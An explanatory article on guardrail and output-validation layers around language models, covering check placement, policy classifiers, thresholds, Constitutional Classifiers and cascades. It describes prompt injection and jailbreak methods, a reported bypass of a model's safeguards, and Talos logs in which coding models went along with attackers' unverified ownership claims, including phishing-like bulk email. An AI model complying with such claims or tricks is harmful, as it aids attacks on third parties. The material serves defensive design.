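# Guardrail and output-validation layers around language models

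## What a guardrail layer is and where its checks sit

A guardrail layer is the set of checks that a company or developer places around a large language model, outside the model. A check is any component that inspects something on its way into or out of the model, such as a customer's message, a document, a proposed payment or a draft answer, and returns a verdict on it. Some checks are a few lines of ordinary code, while others are language models trained to judge text against a written policy. The guarded model is the one whose inputs, actions and outputs the checks inspect.

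"Guardrail" is a loose term. *Safeguarding large language models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), treats "safeguards" and "guardrails" as colloquial names for the same mechanism. Two of the best-known systems, both from 2023, are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for programming checks around a model, and Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that sorts prompts and answers into categories of harm. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) classes NeMo Guardrails as an application framework and Llama Guard as an external filter. A framework can call a filter as one of its checks.

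A shop might run a support assistant on a rented language model. The assistant searches company documents, reads customers' emails and can issue refunds.

### Why training the model to refuse is not enough

Companies that build language models train them to refuse certain requests, and the shop cannot change that training in the model it uses. It can change its own checks in an afternoon. To lower the largest automatic refund from $100 to $50, someone edits one number in one rule. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues make the same distinction in *Foundation Models as Guardrails*. Training adjusts the model's parameters, whereas guardrails run outside the model, so a team can update or replace them without retraining it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes keeping the rules on tool access outside the agent's code as well, so that a compliance team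 can write them without changing the application.

The layer does not replace training either, because its rules cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and a well-trained model will often behave sensibly in the others. Google, explaining its approach to secure agents, argues that neither classical software restrictions nor the model's own judgement is enough alone. The restrictions lack the context a versatile agent needs and can severely limit its usefulness, while the model's judgement can be manipulated. Ramnauth and colleagues add that the effect of training is statistical, because the training examples sample a model's possible conversations only sparsely.

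An instruction in the assistant's prompt, such as "never refund more than $50", is not a check, though builders often rely on it as one. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model, and ranks rules by what it takes to break them. A rule that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs or hostile text overrides the rule. A rule that code verifies fails only through a bug in that code. A rule that rests on a missing capability does not fail. If the refund tool has no way to pay out more than $50, no wording will produce a larger refund. For 67% of the rules attached to the request itself, the programs only asked the model to comply and never verified the result.

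### Four sources of trouble

A customer might type order 5581 instead of 5518 by mistake and ask for a refund on another customer's kettle.

Other customers are malicious. They may try a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model into giving what its safeguards are meant to withhold. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a crude attempt, in which a message tells an agent to ignore its safety instructions and pay out $10,000. A check can stop this before any money moves. Malicious customers may instead lie about the state of the kettle, in a message that contains nothing unusual for a check to detect.

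Malicious content can also come from someone outside the conversation. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. Under Google's definition, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the model carries out the attacker's commands "using the user's authority". For example, if a customer unknowingly forwards an email containing a hidden instruction to request a refund, the request goes out in that customer's name.

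The model can also go wrong without an attacker. In one assistant that Weng and colleagues tested, the model chose a tool from outside its permitted list in all five runs, because it invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue. Of the 60 exploitable weaknesses they traced across the programs, 38 needed an attacker, 5 needed only a model error, and 17 could arise either way, so a builder who considers only attackers will overlook some of them.

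Checks make two kinds of error. A false positive is a permitted item that a check blocks, such as a genuine complaint full of swearing. A false negative is a forbidden item that a check lets through. Both error rates depend on the inputs as well as the product. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted items. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. Meta built the classifier to recognise harmful content, and an injected instruction to move money can look harmless as text.

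### One request from message to reply

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle from order 5518 arrived cracked, asks for the $40 back, and forwards an email from the courier.

**The input check** runs first. It receives the text of the message, so it can detect abuse, a familiar jailbreak pattern or a card number that the customer should not have typed. It cannot check the documents that the search will return or what the model will do next, and it cannot verify that the kettle is cracked.

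**The retrieval check** runs after the search has found the returns policy and the courier's email. It inspects those passages before they enter the model's prompt and can drop or clean any that contain instructions. The check cannot determine from a passage alone how the model will interpret it in combination with the rest of the prompt.

The guarded model then runs, and most checks don't cover this step. NeMo Guardrails, for example, calls the model through its provider and needs no access to its weights or internal scores, as NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* explains. The toolkit can therefore work with a model hosted by another company, and it checks only the model's inputs and outputs.

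**The tool-call check** receives the name of the refund tool and its arguments, say order 5518, $40, customer 771, which are far more precise than prose. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, describes a similar example in which a function compares the user ID in the proposed call with the ID of the logged-in user before the tool runs, and stops the call if they differ. This works because the application sets the session's user ID and the model cannot alter it, even if a prompt injection changes the arguments the model fills in. Google notes that the method may not suit a tool whose parameters lack the information the rule needs. The arguments also don't show whether the model proposed the refund because of the policy or because of a line in the courier's email.

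**The output check** receives the draft reply. It can remove another customer's address or block a reply that promises a free replacement the shop never offers. The refund has already gone through by this point, so blocking the reply will not reverse it. If the draft says the shop has refunded the $40, the output check needs the record of the tool call from the application to confirm it.

Many assistants stream their replies to the customer a few words at a time. In NeMo Guardrails, a setting controls whether the customer receives each chunk before or after the output check inspects it. Sending chunks first feels faster, but NVIDIA warns that the customer may then read content that the check later blocks.

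These checks apply only to actions that pass through them. If a background job can trigger refunds without going through the assistant's tool channel, for example, a check on that channel will never inspect them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent program can act and compares eight designs for controlling them. A gateway, which relays calls between the agent and its tools, receives the full content of every call that passes through it but misses actions that take another route, such as a network connection opened directly by the agent's code. Monitoring inside the operating system's kernel registers nearly every action but doesn't record its content, so it could show that the assistant contacted the payment service but not how much it paid. Five of the 15 routes escape every design except the kernel one. Much of the comparison is derived rather than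 measured, since the test workload exercised four of the routes.

A model call can have checks at each point and still lack the right ones. Weng and colleagues found that 82% of the model calls in their sample had code checks both before and after, but that only 5.3% met every requirement they derived for that call. This standard is strict, since a single shortfall is enough to fail, and they judged only 290 of the 1,697 shortfalls technically exploitable. Typically, the code checked a reply's form when the program needed it to check the meaning. For example, it would confirm that a reply could be read as a tool call, but not that the tool was one of those offered.

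### Two toolkits

NVIDIA calls the checks in NeMo Guardrails "rails" and sorts them by position. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* the order runs as follows:

1. Input rails allow, alter or reject the user's message before the model runs.
2. Retrieval rails filter or transform passages before they enter the prompt.
3. Dialog rails steer the conversation and choose its next step, following flows that the developer writes in Colang, the toolkit's own language.
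4. Execution rails validate what goes into custom actions and tools and what comes out of them.
5. Output rails allow, edit or block the reply.

Unlike the other rails, dialog rails govern a sequence of turns instead of a single item. The shop could use one to make the assistant get an order number before it discusses any refund. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, although the execution rail is the one that protects this shop's money.

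OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, attaches its checks to individual agents and tools, which limits when they run. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails only on the function tools they are attached to. If the shop split its assistant into a reception agent and a refunds agent, with the first handing refund cases to the second, an input guardrail on the refunds agent would never run. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. However, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, tool guardrails don't cover hosted tools or built-in ones, such as the tool for shell commands.

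The SDK also supports human approval for actions that the developer has marked as sensitive. When the model proposes one, the run pauses before the tool executes, and the application can store the run's state. The same run resumes once a person approves or rejects the action, even if that takes hours.

### What a check can decide

A check can return one of six verdicts. It can pass an item, block it, or edit it, for example by masking a card number. It can also have the guarded model try again (a retry), send the request to another, usually less capable, model (a fallback), or escalate the case to a person.

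Few tools offer all six. The validation function in NeMo Guardrails returns passed, modified or blocked. A tool guardrail in OpenAI's SDK can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or halt the run with an error. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check on tool calls that passes, blocks or gives corrective feedback. If the agent runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history.

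Many guard systems for agents still return only yes or no. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) argues that every case this verdict cannot settle must then be escalated to the user, and proposes three outcomes instead: execute, ask, or refuse. For example, if a customer has bought two kettles and reports that one is cracked, the shop's assistant should ask which one. It should refuse a request to send the refund to a card that was never used to pay.

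A verdict also needs code that acts on it. In a browser agent that Weng and colleagues tested, the policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the decision. Configuration can also leave a verdict unenforced. Google's screening service, Model Armor, has an inspect-only mode that blocks nothing. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, this mode is the default when a developer turns on project-wide screening from the command line.

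### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check finishes before the next step starts, while a parallel check runs at the same time as that step. If the input check takes 0.4 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds to write a reply, the user waits 2.4 seconds with a blocking check and 2 seconds with a parallel one.

NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes the tradeoff in an experimental feature of NeMo Guardrails that runs the input check while the model generates a reply. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the other 98% get their replies sooner, but the engine discards any text the model generated for the 2%. If the check finishes first and rejects the message, the engine cancels the reply. If the check finishes first and passes the message, the engine waits for the model. If the model finishes first, the engine holds the reply until the check finishes, so a slow check delays the customer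 but does not let an unscreened request through.

Running input guardrails in parallel with the model, as OpenAI's SDK does by default, works well as long as the model only writes text, because a shop can discard a draft reply if a check fails. But OpenAI cautions that the agent may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers. The shop can't discard a refund, so the checks between a message and the refund tool have to be blocking, meaning that they finish before the tool can run.

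### When a check gives no answer

A check that depends on a separate model or service will sometimes time out, crash or return something unreadable, so the builder has to decide beforehand how the system will respond. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, sets out the usual choice. The system can fail closed, which blocks the request and puts security ahead of availability, or fail open, which lets the request continue without the check.

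Google's products differ in what they do when a guardrail check cannot run. If Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, is unreachable or has an internal error, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform continues without screening, which Google acknowledges can expose unscreened prompts and responses. In Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, the failure setting for Model Armor defaults to closed, meaning that requests are blocked if screening fails. NeMo Guardrails has no general rule, so NVIDIA tells developers to look up each integration's behavior and test how it handles timeouts, provider errors and malformed results.

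The shop can make different choices for different requests. A question about opening hours can go through unscreened without much risk, but a refund should wait for the check. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises failing closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. When a check fails open, the failure is easy to miss because a reply with no block signal looks the same whether it passed screening or was never screened. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* recommends logging skipped screenings separately from clean ones.

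Some systems fail open although nobody chose this as a policy for the whole layer. Weng and colleagues found this in 30 of their 40 programs. In one coding agent, an optional check used a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complied with a security policy, and the code returned "allow" if the reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model failed. Two later guards would have blocked the call if they had received an error, but the check had already turned each error into an ordinary "allow".

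## Policy classifiers: from a written rule to a verdict

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to stop serving customers who threaten staff. Code can enforce a $50 refund limit by comparing two numbers, but no such comparison settles whether a sentence is a threat. For rules about meaning, builders usually turn to a policy classifier, a model that judges whether text breaks a written policy. The shop could build one in six steps:

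1. A manager writes the policy: "Block threats of violence against staff. Allow complaints, however rude."
2. People, or other language models, label example messages as permitted or forbidden.
3. A developer trains a model on the examples until its answers match most of the labels.
4. A customer writes "Refund my kettle or you'll be sorry", and the trained model gives the message a score of 0.7.
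5. Code compares the score with a threshold that the shop has chosen, say 0.6.
6. Because 0.7 is higher, the check returns "block".

The policy doesn't specify whether "you'll be sorry" threatens violence or a bad review, so the people who labelled similar messages decided, perhaps without noticing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) describes research in which human annotators agreed only moderately on text whose harm is implied. When language models do the labelling, some kinds flag too little abuse, while those tuned heavily for safety tend to flag too much. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce the bias.

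### Word lists and patterns

A team can also enforce a rule without training a classifier. A word list blocks any message that contains a listed word, and a regular expression matches a pattern of characters, such as the sixteen digits of a card number. Both take very little compute, give the same verdict every time and make it clear why they fired. A regular expression is the natural choice for card numbers because the rule is about the form of the text.

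Word lists do badly on threats. A list containing "kill" blocks the harmless "I'd kill for a kettle that works" but passes the threat "I know when your shift ends". Kath and colleagues note that online moderation once consisted largely of searching for slurs, and that harassment and scams now often contain no offensive words. Many products therefore combine rule-based filters with trained detectors. *AgentGuardian* (2026) lists two examples, Lakera Guard and LLM-Guard.

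In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a "bag-of-words" model, which registers which words occur but not their order, on seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules. The model never received the rules, yet it solved four of the seven from word choice alone. A classifier with a high score on one of those four may have learned little more than which words tend to go with violations.

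### Fixed categories of harm

Most ready-made classifiers come with a list of harms that their developers chose. Meta's Llama Guard established this approach. As *Opir* (2026) recounts, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a general language model with seven billion parameters, on a safety dataset organised around six categories. The classifier's prompt contains these categories and the text to be checked. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories violated. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of 13 hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons.

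The list is part of the prompt, so a developer can edit it, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) calls it swappable. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) counts the family as tied to its categories, because Meta trained and evaluated each version on the same set. Both descriptions are fair, since a developer can easily delete a category but the verdicts may not change to match.

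Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine categories, including violence, personal information, copyright violation and, for inputs only, jailbreaks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes training it on 1.19 million samples. Some came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. Other Qwen models voted on the labels for much of the data.

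Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content that may or may not be harmful, depending on the context or the policy applied. To find these cases, Qwen split its data into two halves and trained two models on each half, mixing safe and unsafe examples in different proportions so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and Qwen marked an item as controversial if the two models disagreed. Developers can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

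Whether strict or loose mode works better depends on where the people who labelled the test drew the line between safe and unsafe. Qwen reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that get flagged. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, the same model does better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. A company using the model will draw the line in a different place from either dataset.

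Qwen's list has no category for some of the shop's rules, such as the one against promising a free replacement. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a fix that doesn't change the original classifier. It adds small models that use the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to disagree with the deployer's own policy. These models are trained on cases labelled under that policy. The method brought three classifiers closer to the deployer's policy on two datasets of short English exchanges. Two of the classifiers had never been trained on one of the rules, and on one dataset the method let them catch violations of it almost as often as violations of the rules they had been trained on. But agreement with the datasets' human annotators rose in only four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset.

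### A policy supplied at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes two inputs, a written policy and a piece of content to check against it. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies and then gives a conclusion. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier has to infer the policy from the labels. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a review site that starts to worry about fake reviews can write a paragraph defining them and use it the same day.

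OpenAI recommends this design when harms are changing quickly, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, examples are scarce, or a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. The shop's free-replacement rule would fit because the shop may have only a handful of past violations to train on.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from an internal test that applied several policies to each item and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of items, against 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. By this standard, even a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would be correct on only 47% of items.

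The report also describes two limits. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning with a similar internal tool. To reduce this load, it runs small classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on content they flag. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, so developers should not treat it as a reliable record of why the model reached a verdict.

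Some products come with built-in rules that developers can change. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with 27 default categories, which a developer can narrow, extend or replace when calling the classifier.

### Whether the verdict follows the rule

Giving a classifier a rule does not guarantee that the verdict depends on it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by taking conversations that violated a policy, deleting only the rules that each one broke, and running the classifier again. Since nothing in the remaining policy forbade the content, every verdict should have changed to "safe". With Qwen3-4B, a small general model, 64% of verdicts changed, rising to 82% with step-by-step reasoning switched on. With DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically to apply policies supplied at run time, 36% changed. Shuffling the rules, which does not change their meaning, cut DynaGuard's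 accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

Sadhu and colleagues use the term "rule blindness" for cases where a classifier's verdict does not depend on the rule. In one example, a company kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A classifier correctly flagged the case, but it also flagged it when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one and when they removed the rule entirely. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard never receive the rule, so changing it cannot affect their verdicts.

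Li and colleagues built the classifier LPG to overcome this weakness, and it does receive the written policy. Sadhu and colleagues found that LPG named the clause a text violated correctly 91% to 95% of the time. Yet when they replaced that clause with one permitting the same conduct, the verdict barely changed. A correct citation is therefore weak evidence that the cited rule decided the case.

In the same audit, step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem, while every fast detector failed. This supports designs like gpt-oss-safeguard, although the audit did not test that model and Li and colleagues still found that reasoning failed 18% of the time. The shop can run a small version of the experiment on whatever it buys by taking twenty messages that break a rule, reversing the rule, and counting how many verdicts change.

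### A constitution that generates the training data

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers use the written policy earlier, to produce the classifier's training examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this policy a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists both forbidden and permitted categories. The version for chemical weapons forbids acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would tend to treat the whole subject as forbidden.

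A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Other steps translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes the same content in many forms. An automated attacker adds more jailbreak attempts, and contractors supply harmless text. The researchers then fine-tune language models on this data. When a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain, without collecting and labeling real examples by hand.

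One classifier judges the request. Another follows the answer as the guarded model writes it and, after each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. In training, the researchers compare the estimate at every position with the label of the whole answer and add up the errors:

loss = λ · L(next token) + Σ L(label, estimate after T′ tokens), summed over every position T′

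The sum rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. The first term maintains the classifier's general ability to predict text, and λ sets how much that ability counts. In use, a single estimate above the threshold stops the stream. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates run 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, the stream stops at the third token. The drop to 0.4 would not matter, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop.

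Anthropic tested an early version by inviting 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a top reward of $15,000. They knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had counted. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and filed 113 reports. No report contained all ten answers, even at half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. One appeared to, but the researchers traced it to a bug that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

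This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The model blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts with this version in place, compared with 14% on its own.

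These two sets of results describe different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused almost half of all traffic. The evidence for the usable version comes from attacks that the researchers generated automatically. When they applied the improved method to the original subject and replayed a sample of the human attacks, fewer succeeded than before, at a false positive rate of about 1.74%. But people had designed those attacks against the earlier classifiers, and a determined person might have found others that worked against the improved ones.

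### The threshold

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages a month, of which 50 contain real threats. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might catch 35 of the threats and wrongly block 20 complaints. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 might catch 48 threats but wrongly block 300 complaints. The shop would stop 13 more threats but turn away 280 more customers. Changing the threshold can't reduce both missed threats and wrongly blocked complaints, so the shop would need a better classifier to do that.

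The right setting depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a message is forbidden, M the cost of missing a forbidden message and F the cost of blocking a permitted one. Passing the message has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper whenever

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold should be 0.1 if missing a harmful message is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and 0.001 if it is 999 times as bad. At 0.001, the classifier should block even messages that are 99.8% likely to be harmless.

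The formula assumes that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, but this is often untrue of real scores, so developers tend to set thresholds by experiment. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their request and answer classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the rate of wrong blocks on longer conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

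A threshold that suits one kind of text can fail badly on another. Sadhu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard at its default settings on cases about regulation and measured an F1 of 0.158 out of 1. After they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs, the same scores gave an F1 of 0.804. The classifier had ranked the cases fairly well, but its default threshold was in the wrong place. A team could avoid this mistake by labelling even a few dozen of its own messages before accepting a default.

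Anthropic deliberately sets some of its thresholds strictly enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". The margin catches harmful requests that look milder than they are. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary will probably reach only something in the margin.

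Anthropic has published the policy behind the boundary for cybersecurity. It has four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. Dual uses are activities that both defenders and attackers need. Anthropic intends to block everything prohibited or high-risk. The safety margin also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, which Anthropic would mostly prefer to allow, and some benign ones.

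### Claude Fable 5: two classifiers retrained

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a larger safety margin for cybersecurity than in any earlier launch. It gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that Anthropic had trained the new cybersecurity classifiers on forbidden exchanges and on attacks from automated testers.

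Fable 5's biology classifier blocked nearly all requests about biology, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says was intentional. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and legitimate research often involves the same steps. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen. A narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, and Anthropic preferred to release the model for other uses in the meantime. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

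Three days after the launch, the US government placed both models under export controls. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

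In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, for which the developers could produce as many training examples as they liked, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags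 harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

On August 7, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

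Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better separates harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no false-negative rate. Readers therefore can't tell whether the classifier, which blocks 85% less, also misses more of that research.

### Complaints about overblocking

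Security professionals objected to Fable 5's safeguards from the start. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting. Both statements can be true. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers rerouted all of it, the overall rate would be only 2%, but people like Lee would run into the problem constantly.

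In *The story behind the intelligence*, Cisco Talos, the network company's threat-intelligence group, complains more broadly of a "safety penalty" on defenders. Its example is a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data and so delayed the response. Talos argues that attackers can use models without restrictions. The refusal could have come from the model's training as easily as from a classifier, and the delay would have been the same.

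Anthropic does not dispute that its classifiers block legitimate work. It says it expected the frustration and accepted it because misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic and the alternative was to withhold the model for longer. It has promised to keep refining the classifiers, and has introduced a verification programme that gives approved life scientists access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security testers who want Fable 5 for high-risk work still have to wait until Anthropic can limit such access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

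### What the text does not contain

Verification helps because a classifier cannot tell from a request who sent it. A security tester working under contract and a burglar may type the same sentence. Anthropic writes that for high-risk dual uses, the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can state both in the prompt, but the classifier can't confirm them from the text. The shop has the same problem when a message reads "I'm the account holder, please send the refund to my new card". It can use the customer's login to check whether the sender is the account holder.

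Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, examines prompt logs that attackers left behind while using AI coding tools. Often the attacker just claimed to own the target system, or described the work as a contest or an authorised bug hunt, and the model went ahead. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the logs.

One operator wanted to send bulk email disguised as account updates to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first objected that the messages were close to phishing. It withdrew the objection when the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site, and it also offered an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

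In some of the logs, several models asked for a written scope of work or a link to a bug-bounty programme before testing a company's systems, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In the same operator's other sessions, models went ahead after phrases such as "my own server". Asking for documents is better than not asking, but the model cannot authenticate a document pasted into a chat either.

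Talos presents cases without an overall success rate, all from people careless enough to expose their logs. The logs don't always show whether a separate classifier was running or the only safeguard was the model's own training. They are good evidence that unverified claims have worked against commercial models, but not of how often.

A classifier that judges one message at a time also can't detect harm that appears only when several answers are combined. A customer might ask how large a refund the assistant can approve without human approval, whether the limit applies per order or per day, and how soon a new account can request one. Each question is reasonable, but together the answers show how to drain money from the shop in small amounts. Talos found attackers dividing their work in a similar way across sessions and files. One automated toolkit split an operation among more than a dozen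 narrowly tasked agents, and Talos saw little or no sign that any model had objected.

Some classifiers judge an answer together with the request that led to it, which restores part of the context. If someone splits a harmful request into harmless pieces over several days or accounts, only a system that keeps records and connects the pieces can detect it. Anthropic runs that kind of analysis separately from its classifiers, after the conversations are over.

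## Combining checks: cascades, probes and correlated errors

Suppose the shop runs two classifiers on every message, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

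A vendor's published miss rate can't be used as the last factor. The 10% is an average over all attacks, and an attack that gets past one classifier is often hard for the next one to catch, perhaps because it only implies the threat.

Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose 5% of attacks are in a language that none of the shop's classifiers can handle, and the classifiers err independently on the rest. If each classifier misses 10% of attacks overall, two together let through 5.3%, three let through 5.01%, and a hundred would still let through 5%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about using several models as judges, where each extra judge helps less than the number of judges suggests. It also notes that methods for estimating error from how often models agree usually assume independent errors, so they fail when models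 share errors. If both classifiers pass the same attack, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the miss.

Letting either classifier block a message increases wrong blocks. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 2% of permitted messages, again independently. If either one can block, the shop turns away 396 of every 10,000 permitted messages. If the first can only escalate to the second, both must flag a message to block it, and the shop turns away 4. But an attack then succeeds if either classifier misses it, so the miss rate rises to 19%.

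The usual remedy is to make the first check very easy to trigger. If it flags 10% of harmless messages but misses only 1% of attacks, the two checks together miss 10.9% of attacks, barely more than the second would miss alone. Wrong blocks fall to 0.2% if the checks' errors are independent. At worst, they stay at 2%, which happens if the first check flags every harmless message that the second would block. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Its main attraction is that the expensive second check runs on only about a tenth of the traffic.

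### Two checks with half the conversation each

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so each received only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks, found in further testing, that exploited this split. Some spread a harmful request so thinly through other material that the input classifier did not detect it. Others produced answers that looked harmless without the request.

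The shop could run into the second problem even when the customer isn't trying to trick the assistant. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to confirm that a certain person lives at 12 Mill Lane, and the assistant answers "Yes". An output check that receives only the word "Yes" can't detect that the answer confirms someone's address.

Attacks of this kind make the model perform worse, because it has to work with disguised text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that lowers performance less.

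Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it. It first judges the request alone. Then, as the guarded model writes, it judges each new batch of tokens in light of everything before it. It stores its computations on the earlier text so that it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The researchers used their input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it both sides of the conversation, with no special training needed. This cost about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, which used a smaller model to judge the answers.

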